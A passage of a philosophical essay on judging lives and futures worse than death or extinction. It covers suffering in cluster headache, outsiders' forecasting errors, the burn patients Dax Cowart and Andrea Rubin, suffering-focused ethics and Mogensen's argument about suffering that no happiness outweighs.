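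It is harder to say how common these thoughts are among all patients. Van Obberghen and colleagues combined ten studies of 34,180 people. In studies that recruited from headache clinics, neurology clinics and patients' associations, 44.6 per cent had had suicidal thoughts and 5.1 per cent had attempted suicide. In two studies of health records, the figures were 5.2 and 1.1 per cent. The researchers conclude that the overall risk does not appear to be higher than in the general population.

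Neither figure for suicidal thoughts is a good estimate for the typical patient. Specialist clinics see the worst cases, and these studies generally asked whether patients had ever had such thoughts. Health records include only the thoughts that patients disclosed and doctors wrote down, over a few years at most. Comparing patients with similar people who do not have the condition is more informative. *Risks of suicide in migraine, non-migraine headache, back, and neck pain* reports two studies that did this and found that patients had 2.0 and 2.5 times the odds of suicidal thoughts, even after accounting for depression and demoralization. So the conclusion that there is no overall excess is probably too reassuring.

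Pain may not be the only cause of suicidal thoughts in patients with cluster headache. Koo, Bayoumi and colleagues (2021), in *Demoralization predicts suicidality in patients with cluster headache*, studied 100 patients and found a strong link between suicidal thoughts and demoralization, a state of hopelessness and feeling unable to cope. The link with depression was much weaker and could have been due to chance. A patient having an attack is in pain, but may also despair at the thought of hundreds more.

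### Measuring extreme suffering

Common measures of wellbeing can miss extreme but intermittent suffering. Someone who has mostly good days and a few unbearable hours might reasonably give a middling answer when asked how satisfied they are with their life overall.

The Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS), which campaigns for better treatment of severe pain, has proposed measuring suffering directly. It asks people to rate their suffering from 0 to 10, where 10 is literally unbearable. Its measures include years lived with severe suffering, which counts time at 7 or above, and days lived with extreme suffering, which counts time at 9 or above. The second uses days because even a short time at that level matters.

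OPIS tried these measures in an online pilot survey of 485 people between September 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated how they felt at that moment and estimated how much of a year they had spent at each level of suffering from the conditions that had affected them worst. The 45 people who gave usable answers about cluster headache reported an average of 112 days of extreme suffering a year.

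That figure is almost certainly too high. OPIS points out that three hours of severe attacks a day add up to about 11 days a year for someone who has them for three months, and about 45 for someone who has them all year. Given the usual mix of episodic and chronic cases, the average would be about 17 days. Another estimate, which covers only the pain of the attacks and allows for treatment, is about one day. Respondents probably counted whole days or weeks as extreme when the worst suffering came in shorter spells, although fear of the next attack may also be serious suffering.

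Ratings of current suffering avoid this problem, but few people could fill in a questionnaire during a severe attack, so the survey would have missed many of the worst moments. Of the 42 people who still had cluster headaches and named them as their main source of suffering, only four rated their current suffering at 9 or 10.

OPIS recruited partly through patient support groups and social media, and respondents' average life satisfaction was only 4.8 out of 10, compared with about 6.7 in rich countries. Many conditions had only a handful of usable answers. For example, the average of 90 days of extreme suffering from loneliness is based on nine people's answers. The survey can't establish how much extreme suffering there is in the world, but it shows that people sometimes give their highest ratings to conditions that outsiders might consider mild.

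Life satisfaction scores may reveal little about extreme pain. The 42 people with cluster headaches rated their satisfaction with life at 5.5 on average, higher than the sample as a whole and slightly above the balance point of 5.30 in the Happier Lives Institute's pilot. Someone who saw only that score would not know that many people with this illness have at times thought it would be better to die.

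### Why outsiders err in both directions

The evidence about dialysis seems to conflict with the evidence about pain. In *Affective Forecasting*, Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe how people tend to overestimate how intense and lasting their emotional reactions will be. They attribute this partly to the focusing illusion and partly to people's failure to foresee how quickly they will adapt. This general tendency makes it puzzling that people underestimate pain.

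Van Boven and colleagues suggest that both errors come from failing to predict what people will pay attention to. Outsiders expect people to feel worse than they do in situations that leave them free to think about ordinary life, and better than they do in situations that keep drawing their attention to whatever is upsetting. For example, people who had recently ended a relationship underestimated how bad they would feel on Valentine's Day, when reminders are hard to avoid.

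For illness, this means outsiders overrate how long a lasting loss will dominate a person's experience but underrate how bad an intense state is while it lasts. They imagine that a paralysed person thinks about being paralysed all day, but that a person in agony, though in a terrible situation, can still think about other things.

This account would also explain why trying out a condition only sometimes helps people judge it. Van Boven and colleagues warn that wearing a blindfold gives people a sense of becoming blind, but not of having lived without sight for years. Putting a hand in ice water is a better guide to cold, because an hour of severe cold does not become easier to ignore, as blindness might.

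Another proposed explanation is that researchers have measured different things. Studies that find overestimates usually ask people how they will feel, while studies of empathy gaps often look at what people want or do. The ice-water experiment fits this explanation, since the groups differed in their choices but not in their ratings. The torture experiments fit it less well, because people in pain also gave higher pain ratings. Both explanations may be partly right.

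The account based on attention makes several predictions that researchers could test:

- Outsiders should be too gloomy about a cluster headache patient's life between bouts, but not gloomy enough about the attacks.
- Asking outsiders to think through an ordinary day should make them less pessimistic about paralysis, but it should do little to change their view of constant severe pain.
- People with constant severe pain should rate their own condition lower than outsiders do, as depressed patients do.
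- Harm that arrives at random should be worse, compared with what outsiders expect, than the same amount of harm on a fixed schedule.

Nobody seems to have tested these predictions together. A good test would repeat the dialysis study with people who have severe nerve pain, recording their moods at random moments and asking healthy people to guess the results. Researchers would also need to decide in advance which conditions hold a person's attention, for instance by asking patients how often they think about their illness. Otherwise they could explain any result by deciding afterwards whether the condition held people's attention.

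Prolonged solitary confinement is a difficult case for the account. Prisoners might get used to it because it is a lasting loss, but it also removes most of the activities that could distract them. In the OPIS survey, none of the 18 people who had been in solitary confinement chose it as one of their worst experiences, though OPIS suspects their stays were short. If the account is right, outsiders are too pessimistic about prisoners who can still read, work or talk to someone, and too optimistic about those who have nothing to do.

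The experiments also did not test whether anyone would rather be dead. Many people already think that a life of constant agony is worse than death, and if they underrate agony, they would judge that life even worse if they pictured it more accurately. By contrast, a more accurate picture of a life like that of the dialysis patients can change people's judgment of it from bad to good. The sceptical argument's second premise, that people judge imagined lives too bleakly, therefore gives no reason to withdraw the judgment that a life of constant agony is worse than death.

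## Whose verdict counts: the outsider, the person at the time or the survivor

People in a condition don't always give one consistent answer about it, though comparing their reports with outsiders' guesses assumes that they do. A prisoner under torture may beg to die and, twenty years later, be glad to be alive. Someone who only imagines the torture may judge that life differently from the prisoner at either time.

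### Two burn patients

In a well-known medical case, a 1973 gas explosion in Texas killed Dax Cowart's father and burned about two-thirds of Cowart's skin. Cowart, who was 25, lost his sight and most of his fingers. His treatment lasted 14 months, and he compared it to being skinned alive. He repeatedly asked the doctors to stop and let him die. A psychiatrist judged him capable of making that decision, but his mother consented to treatment and the doctors carried on, as Gerrek recounts in *Getting Past Dax* (2018).

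Cowart recovered and became a lawyer. In *Confronting Death* (Cowart and Burt, 1998), a public conversation with the law professor Robert Burt, he said he was happier than most people. He admitted he had been wrong to think that life with his disabilities would not be worthwhile, although it took him seven years to reach that point. But he still thought he should have been free to refuse treatment. His main reason, with disability a distant second, had been pain worse than he had known was possible, and he knew he would not want to go through it again.

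In hospital, Cowart was therefore judging the pain from experience, but he was still largely imagining what it would be like to live as a blind man. Burt suggests that Cowart brought to his new condition the attitudes of someone who had always been proud of his physical strength. According to his mother, he expected to end up selling pencils on a street corner. He later admitted that he had been wrong about disability, but not that he had been wrong about the pain.

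Accounts differ on what Cowart finally concluded. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, reports that even in his happy later life Cowart wished he had died, and thought no happiness could make up for what he had suffered. Queensborough Community College's *Rights, Truth and Consent* describes him at 48 as glad to be alive but convinced that survival had required far too much pain. With Burt, he mainly defended the right to refuse treatment, which someone can do without wishing they had died. He also learned that the hospital could have done much more to relieve his pain, so death was not the only alternative to agony.

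Andrea Rubin's case is the reverse. In 2014, when she was 49, a car fire burned 58 per cent of her body, and surgeons amputated her lower right arm. Doctors kept her sedated for about two months. Her friends pleaded with them to let her die because they were sure she would not want to live that way, but her father supported treatment. Rubin told Gerrek that her friends were right about what she would have chosen, but that the doctors would have been wrong to let her die.

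Gerrek also cites interviews with burn survivors two to nine years after their injuries. None of the survivors thought withdrawing treatment would have been right for them, but the interviews leave out everyone who died. Rubin, too, had excruciating pain when nurses changed her dressings, but she found it tolerable largely because she felt they were doing what they could to relieve it. Her verdict and Cowart's may differ more because of how their hospitals handled pain than because of their injuries.

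### The case against outsiders' intuitions

Rubin's friends knew her well but had never lived with such injuries. Reynolds's *Against Intuitive Horribleness* argues that intuitions like theirs create the disability paradox. Reynolds thinks the flaw is in the intuition, while many researchers look for one in disabled people's testimony, such as adaptive preferences. Outsiders who trust the intuition over the testimony, and ignore what researchers have learned about these lives, also treat disabled people unjustly by refusing to see them as credible witnesses to their own experience.

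Reynolds explains the error as confusing an event with a way of life. Someone who imagines losing a leg may picture the amputation, perhaps without an anaesthetic. But living for decades as a wheelchair user is different from the operation, just as being a parent is different from the pain of childbirth. For the same reason, a person who became paralysed two weeks ago is not yet an authority on living with paralysis. If that person says life is no longer worth living, Reynolds would compare the claim with the testimony of people who have been paralysed for years, though Reynolds does not treat any single person's testimony as decisive.

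The advice to listen to people with experience also applies to agony, but there it leads to a much less reassuring conclusion. Reynolds notes that the argument about amputation assumes the injury leaves no lasting nerve pain, which could in itself make a life worse. Reynolds adds that living with chronic pain does not teach someone what torture is like, or the other way round. The contentment of wheelchair users is therefore poor evidence about torture.

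People who have been tortured often describe it as worse than anything they had imagined. Vinding quotes Jean Améry, whom the Gestapo tortured, on how little his earlier knowledge of torture had prepared him for the first blow. The journalist Jacobo Timerman, a prisoner of the Argentine military regime, concluded that he could not convey the pain to anyone else. The contrast between an event and a way of life also no longer holds if the event never ends. An amputation is over quickly, but pain makes up most of a life of constant agony.

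### A presumption that life is worth living

Some patients cannot tell anyone how they judge their own lives. Brain scans show that roughly 15 per cent of people diagnosed as being in a vegetative state are aware. For example, when researchers ask them to imagine playing tennis, the appropriate parts of their brains become active. Neurologists call this condition cognitive motor dissociation. In *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, the philosopher Mackenzie Graham argues that the burden of proof is on those who say such lives are not worth living.

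Graham gives two reasons. First, letting someone die normally harms them, so anyone who thinks a particular death would be an exception should show why. Second, healthy people are often wrong about severe disability, so their intuitions about a condition this unfamiliar deserve even less trust.

Graham then asks whether any of the main theories of wellbeing could meet the burden. If wellbeing is pleasure, these patients may still enjoy music or a massage. If it is getting what one wants, their wants may have changed since the injury. If it consists of goods such as knowledge and friendship, they may still learn things and benefit from being loved and cared for. One man, whom doctors had thought vegetative for 12 years, answered questions through a scanner and said he was not in pain and enjoyed watching hockey on television.

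This supports doubt rather than optimism, because Graham accepts that these patients can probably feel pain, that many receive little stimulation in long-term care, and that some may not have lives worth living.

Graham also accepts that severe enough suffering would meet the burden of proof, so the presumption does not protect a life known to be full of agony. The decision is harder when nobody knows whether a patient's life is worth continuing. Let *p* be the chance that it is, *g* the good of continuing it if it is, and *b* the harm of continuing it if it is not. On average, continuing is better if *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*b*. If the worst likely outcome is boredom, and *b* is half of *g*, *p* only has to be above one in three. But if the patient might be in agony, and *b* is twenty times *g*, *p* has to be above 95 per cent.

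These invented numbers illustrate why a presumption that works well for disability may be too weak a guide where agony is a real possibility. In a hospital, the sensible response is usually to investigate and treat the pain before considering death. The presumption also applies only when death would harm someone who already exists, so it gives no reason to create a new life of the same kind.

### Choosing a life one can't imagine

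Rubin's change of view is an example of what philosophers call a transformative experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that such an experience teaches people something they could not have learned without having it, and also changes who they are, including what they care about. Tasting an unfamiliar fruit may do only the first, while falling in love can do both. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) gives the example of choosing whether to become a vampire. People can't know what being a vampire is like until they are one, so it is unclear how they could compare it with staying human. They could ask vampires, but becoming a vampire has changed the people who now recommend it.

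Paul's best-known examples, such as becoming a parent, are experiences people often choose. *Expanding transformative experience* (Carel and Kidd, 2019) extends the idea to harmful experiences that arise from human vulnerability and affliction.

Sebo and Paul (2019) distinguish two problems. People don't have good evidence about how valuable the new life would be for them, and it is unclear whether they should consider only their present preferences or also defer to the ones they expect to have later. Better information could help with the first but would not settle the second. Even if Rubin had foreseen her later life perfectly, she might have disliked the prospect of becoming someone who was content with it.

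There is a good argument for giving accident victims' later preferences more weight. Someone who declines to become a vampire goes on living as a human, but Rubin could not return to her old life. Her earlier preferences were formed for that life, and her only remaining choice was between the new life and death.

Paul thinks the problem arises for only some of the things people have never tried. They can sensibly avoid being eaten by sharks without imagining it, because every outcome is bad whatever it feels like. Critics reply that this is hard to reconcile with the rest of her view, since there is no clear line between such cases and ordinary transformative experiences.

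As with the shark attack, nobody needs to experience torture to know it is bad. But judging that a life is worse than death also requires knowing how bad the torture is, how long it lasts and what else the life contains. Améry's testimony suggests that outsiders can't grasp even how bad the torture is.

As Bykvist explains in *Transformative Experience* (2015), a review of Paul's book, her own solution is that people can choose rationally if they value discovering what the new life is like, whether or not it turns out to be good. That might be a reason to have a child but is hardly a reason to accept torture, so her solution does not help here.

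### The authority of the person in agony

Some writers who give priority to preventing suffering think that the person in agony has special authority. Vinding argues roughly as follows:

1. When people consider some pain worth enduring for a later pleasure, we usually accept their judgment.
2. To be consistent, we should also accept it when they consider their pain so bad that no good could make up for it.
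3. Someone in extreme bliss might make the opposite claim, that this pleasure makes up for any suffering. The two claims conflict, so we need some way to decide between them.
4. We should side with whoever is worst off.

Vinding applies this only to suffering that meets two conditions. The sufferers must find it unbearable, meaning that they could not consent to it however hard they tried, and they must think, if only for a moment, that no good could outweigh it. In his view, preventing such moments should come before everything else.

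Brian Tomasik reaches a similar view in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* (Reducing Suffering) by considering a person at a single moment, or "person-moment". Someone might agree while calm to be tortured for a large enough reward, but once the torture starts, they might give up the whole reward to make it stop. Tomasik suggests treating suffering as impossible to compensate if the person would press a "stop" button at any point during it. People could still accept ordinary pain, such as a hard training run, to get something they want.

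The cluster headache patients who thought during an attack that it would be better to die might meet this test. But wanting to die is not quite the same as judging that nothing could outweigh the pain, and the researchers did not ask about that judgment. Vinding acknowledges that observers usually can't tell how a sufferer would answer.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, which is a moral choice rather than evidence about whose judgment is more accurate. Tomasik acknowledges this: if a person's judgment during one moment of agony is enough to reject a bargain, a judgment made during one moment of bliss could equally well be enough to accept one, however much suffering followed. Tomasik sides with the person in agony because this fits Tomasik's own moral intuitions, and says there is no impartial way to decide. Vinding adds that one can doubt whether bliss that would justify any amount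 of suffering exists, whereas people have actually made the corresponding claim about suffering.

The view also has a serious drawback, because it implies that a split second of unbearable suffering is worse than any length of intense suffering that people can just about endure. Vinding accepts this in theory, but adds that in practice intense pain that lasts long enough almost always becomes unbearable.

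### Does agony distort judgment?

One reply is that people in agony can't think properly. Tomasik quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who observed that pain makes it hard to think about anything else and lowers the priority of almost all other goals. Someone who says that nothing could make the pain worth enduring may be unable to think about anything that might. Similarly, someone craving a drug would trade their health for it, but we don't conclude that the drug is worth more than their health.

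Burn medicine offers some support for this reply. Rubin doubts that patients with injuries like hers can make such decisions early on, and another survivor whom Gerrek quotes thought it took him at least three weeks to understand his condition. In 1978 the US National Institutes of Health took a similar view of patients in shock.

But Winslade recalls in *A Tribute for Dax Cowart (1947-2019)* that in a 1974 documentary Cowart argued calmly and rationally for his right to decide, although he was heavily medicated. Decades after the pain ended, Cowart still believed that surviving had not been worth enduring it, so pain narrowing his attention can't fully explain his view.

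A person in agony knows better than anyone how bad it is at that moment, and being unable to think about anything else is part of what makes it so bad. But to conclude that no later good could outweigh the agony, they have to compare the two, and they may be in no state to consider the later good.

Tomasik describes a thought experiment by Elliot Olds in which someone can want relief from torture without rejecting the bargain that led to it. Suppose someone agrees to be tortured in return for a reward and then can't bear it. They can either cease to exist or go back to the moment before they agreed, with no memory of what followed. If they go back, they will agree again and face the same torture. Someone who still prefers going back wants relief but has not rejected the bargain. Tomasik would choose not to exist, but other people might not.

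### Does later endorsement settle it?

Another reply is that the survivor's view also counts. If Rubin is glad that doctors kept her alive, it seems odd to give her view during a few terrible months more weight than her own view for the rest of her life. People who ask to die can also change their minds. According to Graham, the one locked-in patient in Rousseau and colleagues' study who wished for euthanasia in 2007 no longer did in 2013.

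How much this matters depends partly on whether later happiness can compensate the person who suffered. On the ordinary view it can, because the same person experiences both. But Tomasik thinks the person-moment in agony is never compensated, even if later moments are happy. On that view, Rubin's later happiness is almost like a benefit to someone else, and Vinding cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's principle that benefits to one person can't make up for burdens on another. Most people don't think of themselves as a series of separate moments, though, and someone who did would also find it hard to explain why they should save for old age.

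Survivors can also be glad to be alive now without thinking that the pain was worth it, as Cowart's case shows. Similarly, only about half of the happy respondents in the French survey of locked-in patients wanted resuscitation. Rubin says outright that stopping treatment would have been a mistake, which is stronger evidence of endorsement than a good mood would be.

Even explicit endorsement has a weakness, because memories of pain fade. Cowart told Burt that he could no longer fully appreciate what a burn patient goes through, because the mind "mercifully blocks out much of that pain". This fits one of the ice-water experiments, although another found that people retain some memory of pain.

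If survivors have forgotten much of the pain, they may be underestimating how bad it was when they say that surviving was worth it. But forgetting makes the opposite verdict more credible, because survivors like Cowart say it was not worth it even though they no longer remember much of the pain.

Vinding's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* gives a broader reason to doubt people's judgments when they look back on their lives. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had students' phones prompt them at random moments to say whether they would relive the experience they had just had. On average, they said no 72 per cent of the time. Metzinger speculates that people tell themselves a flattering story about their lives that hides how many moments are unpleasant.

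This was a small pilot, and Metzinger did not treat the result as significant. An ordinary bus journey can also be pleasant without being worth repeating. And the healthy volunteers in the dialysis study remembered their week as less pleasant than the moods they had recorded, which is the opposite of what this theory predicts. So we have better reason to distrust survivors' memories of extreme pain than their overall view of their lives.

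A more serious limit is that some people never get to look back on their suffering. Vinding describes people whose captors tortured them for weeks and then killed them, including a Japanese teenager who repeatedly begged to die during 44 days of captivity in 1988 and 1989. Had they lived, they might have looked back and been glad, but this does not answer the objection, because the later life that might have compensated them did not happen. Relying on survivors leaves these people out, though they are among those with the strongest reason to think that death would have been better. It also leaves out anyone whose suffering never lets up.

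### Which judge for which question

No one of the three is best placed on everything:

| Question | Best-placed judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How bad is this pain now? | The person in pain | May be unable to communicate |
| What is it like to live with this disability? | People who have lived with it for years | Those who died or could not answer are missing |
| Is life likely to become worth living again? | People who have come through the same thing, and outsiders who have studied many such cases | Past patients may have had different care or prospects |
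| Was the suffering worth it? | Nobody has a full view | The sufferer may not see the later good, and the survivor may have forgotten the cost |

Outsiders judge best when they rely on records instead of imagination. A doctor who has followed hundreds of burn patients can tell a new patient how many recovered, how long it took and how many died, which neither the patient nor a single survivor could know. Burt wanted doctors to use that knowledge to argue with patients who refuse treatment. Cowart agreed that doctors should explain what was possible and challenge the patient's reasons. But he thought the discussion should last no longer than a day for a patient in pain like his.

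Who should make the decision is a separate question. Parsi and Winslade note in *Why Dax's Case Still Matters* that bioethicists now take for granted that a competent patient may refuse even life-saving treatment. Patients have this right even if they are wrong about the future. Cowart claimed this right while admitting that he had been wrong about life with a disability.

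## From a life worse than death to a world worse than extinction

Some lives may be worse than death, but it does not follow that a world containing them is worse than an empty one, because the same world may contain many more people whose lives are good. It also does not follow that a world is no worse than an empty one if everyone in it has good reason to go on living, because some philosophers would still think it better if none of those lives had begun. Judging a whole world from the lives in it requires further premises, so people who agree about every life can still disagree about the world.

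### One world, several verdicts

Imagine a future with 100 people. Ninety have mildly good lives, each worth +1, and ten have terrible lives, each worth −5. An empty world is worth 0.

Total utilitarians rank worlds by adding up everyone's wellbeing. They value this world at 90 − 50 = +40 and so prefer it to an empty one, even though a tenth of its people have lives not worth living. Someone who counts suffering double gets 90 − 100 = −10 and prefers the empty world, as does anyone who counts suffering more than 1.8 times as much as happiness. Other people think that no amount of happiness for some can make up for lives this bad for others. They would prefer the empty world even if there were only one terrible life among a billion good ones.

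Outsiders' errors affect these verdicts in different ways. Suppose the ninety people have disabilities or little freedom, and each of their lives is really worth +3, but outsiders picture them too bleakly. Or suppose the ten terrible lives are really worth −10 each, but outsiders underrate the agony in them.

| | As outsiders see it | Mild lives really +3 | Terrible lives really −10 | Both corrections |
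|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering and happiness count equally | +40 | +220 | −10 | +170 |
| Suffering counts double | −10 | +170 | −110 | +70 |
| No happiness can outweigh such lives | Worse than empty | Worse than empty | Worse than empty | Worse than empty |

Either correction can change the verdict of someone who adds up wellbeing, but not of someone who thinks happiness can't outweigh such suffering.

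### Lives worth continuing and lives worth starting

Most people in a long future are not yet born, so comparing such a future with extinction depends mostly on which lives are worth starting.

A life can be worth continuing even if it wasn't worth starting, and even if the zero point is the same for both. Suppose a woman's childhood is so painful that it is worth −6, and the rest of her life will be worth +2. At 18 she has every reason to go on, but her life as a whole is worth −4. If she says at 30 that she is glad to be alive, this is much better evidence about the years ahead of her than about whether it was good that her life began. This difference would matter for people born into a bad future. It is no reason to dismiss what the patients in the studies of illness said, because most of them had good years before the bad ones.

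Benatar goes much further and thinks that hardly any life is worth starting. As Mogensen explains, Benatar's argument rests on a difference between pain and pleasure. If someone never exists, the absence of their pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of their pleasure is not bad, because nobody misses it. Existing therefore has a drawback compared with never existing, and no advantage. Since practically every life includes some pain, Benatar concludes that it would be better if there were no more people or other conscious beings.

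Evidence that patients are glad to be alive doesn't refute this argument. But the argument doesn't single out bad futures, because it applies even to a blissful life with one headache in it. Someone who thinks extinction would be better than a permanent dictatorship but not better than a flourishing democracy needs a different reason.

Mogensen finds a flaw in it by comparing three possibilities for a man called Csaba:

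- He never exists.
- He has two periods of mild pleasure, each worth 1, and no pain.
- He has a period of bliss worth 5, then a period of mild suffering worth −1.

Benatar accepts that we should be indifferent between a painless, mildly pleasant life and never existing. But the life with bliss seems better for Csaba than the mild one, since he gains 4 in the first period and loses only 2 in the second. If so, it can't be worse for him than never existing. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would have to deny that it can ever be better to suffer a little at one time for much greater happiness at another, which is very hard to believe.

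Critical-level utilitarians think a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some positive level *c*. They calculate a world's value by subtracting *c* from each person's wellbeing and adding up the results. If *c* is 2, a world of 100 people at +1 is worth −100, even though all their lives are worth living.

The main attraction of the critical-level view is that it avoids what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. On the total view, which simply adds up wellbeing, for any population with excellent lives there is a better one made up of many more people whose lives are barely worth living. The choice between the two views matters for the future Hanson has described, in which copied minds that last only minutes or hours do most of the work. Mogensen notes that such short lives would probably fall below a positive critical level, so this future could be a catastrophe on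 the critical-level view and very good on the total view.

But the critical-level view also has an implication that few people would accept. If *c* is 2, adding ten people with terrible lives at −5 contributes −70, while adding 100 people with mildly good lives at +1 contributes −100. So on this view, it is better to add the ten terrible lives.

### Freedom and dignity apart from wellbeing

People who object to a comfortable world run by AI often argue that it lacks freedom or dignity, rather than that its inhabitants are unhappy. They think freedom and dignity matter even if nobody misses them.

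The closest well-developed theory is perfectionism, which holds that excellence in the arts, science, politics or sport is good in itself, apart from anyone's wellbeing. In the *Iliad*, Achilles has to choose between a short, glorious life and a long, contented one, which is naturally seen as a choice between two kinds of good. Mogensen points out that excellence of this kind seems to have no negative counterpart, since people can fail to develop their abilities but can't develop them to a negative degree.

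If freedom is like that, a world without it lacks something of great value. That makes it worse than a free world, but it doesn't make it worse than an empty one, which has no freedom either. Someone who prefers the empty world needs a further premise, and there are two obvious candidates.

One view is that some goods should be averaged and not added. The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks this is plausible for excellence. Mogensen's example is Francis Ford Coppola, whose career might have been a greater achievement if he had retired after *Apocalypse Now*. By the same reasoning, thousands of years of comfortable dependence could make humanity's history a lesser achievement. This may be a reason to regret such an ending, but it is odd to count it against the existence of people who are enjoying their lives.

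The other is that subjection is bad in itself, not just the absence of something good. Mogensen suggests that justice may work this way: injustice makes a world worse, but justice doesn't make it better. An empty world contains no injustice. If 100 contented subjects each have lives worth +3, but the wrong done to each counts as −4, their world is worth −100. This view is coherent, but it requires the wrong to outweigh all the friendship, music and affection in the subjects' lives, even if the subjects disagree. It also counts to some extent against every future with people in it, since all will contain some injustice.

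Values other than wellbeing can also favour survival. The philosopher Johann Frick argues that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, much as one might preserve a great painting. Robert Nozick, by contrast, thought that after the Holocaust the end of humanity would no longer be a special tragedy. Mogensen doubts that Frick's argument could justify survival if the future held so much suffering that total utilitarians would prefer extinction, because that much suffering would suggest that humanity is not valuable on the whole.

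### The procreation asymmetry

Many people think there is a strong reason not to have a child whose life would be full of suffering, but no comparable reason to have a child who would be happy. The procreation asymmetry, a claim about value that fits this intuition, holds that adding a life not worth living makes the world worse, but adding a life worth living makes it neither better nor worse. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "neutral about making happy people".

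This view seems to favour extinction. In the world of 100 people, the ten terrible lives would count for −50 and the ninety good ones for nothing. The philosopher Nils Holtug has argued that this view implies it would be better to let humanity die out, since among billions of future people a few are bound to be miserable.

John Broome, a leading critic of the asymmetry, argues that its neutral half can't mean that adding a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before. If it did, adding someone at wellbeing level 5 and adding the same person at level 6 would be equally good, although the second is better for that person and worse for nobody. The neutral half must therefore mean that the larger population is neither better than the smaller one, nor worse, nor exactly as good.

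The looser version has a strange consequence, which a case with two people illustrates:

| | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| World A | 5 | Never exists |
| World B | 5 | 1 |
| World C | 4 | 4 |

C is better than B, because its total is higher and both people have an equal share. B is not worse than A, because it only adds a life worth living. So C is not worse than A either. If it were, A would be better than C and therefore better than B. But Afryea loses something in the move from A to C, and the only other change is the added life, which is supposed to be neutral. The addition has therefore cancelled out Afryea's loss. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" and rejects it.

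Defenders of the asymmetry usually reply that a bad thing plus a neutral thing need not add up to a bad thing. Mogensen points out that this reply also defeats Holtug's argument that some miserable lives combined with many happy ones, which the asymmetry counts as neutral, are bad overall. The happy lives may cancel the misery, but they may equally cancel whatever else is good about humanity's survival, so defenders of the asymmetry will also have difficulty showing that extinction would be bad. Consistent defenders can condemn a future in which nobody has a life worth living, but they have no clear verdict on one that contains both happy and miserable lives.

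### Mogensen's argument about suffering that nothing outweighs

The view that no happiness can outweigh the worst suffering may look like an extreme starting point. But Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives a version of it from five premises that many people would accept separately:

1. Completeness: of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
2. Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
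3. Separability: the ranking of two populations does not depend on people who exist, equally well off, in both.
4. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living.
5. However many good lives we add to a world, adding enough lives that are not worth living alongside them makes the world worse overall, even if those lives fall only just short.

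The first step is to strengthen the fourth premise so that it applies to a single tortured life. Suppose that one tortured life were at least as good as some number *k* of slightly bad lives. Then two tortured lives would be at least as good as 2*k* slightly bad ones, three at least as good as 3*k*, and so on. With enough tortured lives, this would contradict the fourth premise, so one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad ones.

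By the fifth premise, however many blissful lives are added to a world, adding enough slightly bad lives with them would make the whole addition a change for the worse. One tortured life is worse than all of those slightly bad lives together, so replacing them with the tortured life would make the result even worse. Therefore no number of blissful lives can make up for a single tortured one.

Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion and is more interested in what we would have to give up to avoid it. Completeness is the easiest of the structural premises to give up, because some populations may be too different to rank. But without it, the other premises still imply that some number of tortured lives outweighs any amount of happiness. A natural figure for that number is ten billion, which the philosopher Tim Mulgan used in a similar comparison. One estimate of the expected number of future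 people is 10²⁸, so there would be ten billion tortured lives if just one person in a billion billion lived such a life.

The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels reject transitivity. They imagine starting with torture and repeatedly replacing the pain with a slightly milder one that lasts much longer. Each step seems to make things worse, yet the very long, mild discomfort at the end seems better than the torture. Mogensen cannot take this option seriously, and it is unclear how anyone could rank futures at all without transitivity.

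People who care about average wellbeing have a reason to reject separability, because whether a new person raises the average depends on how well off everyone else is. But everyone else includes the dead, so, as Parfit objected, our decision whether to have children would depend on research into the lives of the ancient Egyptians.

Total utilitarians reject the fourth premise because they think enough small harms add up to any large one. If a tortured life is worth −1,000 and a slightly bad one −0.01, then 100,000 slightly bad lives are as bad as one tortured life. They therefore accept that ten billion lives of unrelieved agony could be better than a vast number of lives that are almost worth living. Many people find this very hard to believe, but Mogensen suggests that the argument gives them a reason to believe it. One could instead say that neither population is better, but given the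 other premises, this still implies that the extinction of all sentient life would not be worse than a wonderful future that contained enough tortured lives.

The fifth premise fails if some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad ones can outweigh them. On lexical total utilitarianism, each life has one score for what is deeply important, such as autonomy or meaning, and another for lesser pleasures and pains. We add up each score across people and compare the deep totals first, using the other totals only to break ties. A slightly bad life has a deep score of zero, so a trillion of them can't outweigh one life with a positive deep score. The drawback is that anyone who holds this view must approve of a world with one splendid life and a trillion people whose lives are not worth living.

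This view also applies to the comfortable world without freedom, though it treats autonomy as part of wellbeing. If people who lack autonomy have a deep score of zero, their comforts make their world slightly better than an empty one. If the score is negative, their world is worse than an empty one, however comfortable they are. People who disagree about such a world may be disagreeing about whether lacking autonomy is neutral or bad.

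Some philosophers defend the conclusion with cases like Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child. Many readers sympathize with the citizens who leave. Mogensen thinks they sympathize because it is wrong to use a child this way, not because the city's happiness is too small to outweigh the suffering. Mogensen would not react the same way if the child lived in a distant country and the city's happiness did not depend on the child's misery but would be lost in the effort to end it.

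The most serious objection is that the conclusion seems to favour extinction, since at least one more tortured life is almost certain to occur. Many philosophers think a similar implication refutes views on which only suffering counts, though Simon Knutsson disagrees. Mogensen replies that the threshold for a tortured life might be so low that nobody will ever fall below it, and that a ranking of outcomes does not by itself settle what anyone ought to do. The threshold applies to whole lives, so someone like Dax Cowart, who endured months of agony and then had decades of happiness, might be far above it. Vinding's view instead gives priority to preventing the moments of agony themselves.

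The argument depends most on two premises for which we have to imagine unlimited numbers of people, and our intuitions may not be reliable at that scale.

### How the public weighs happiness against suffering

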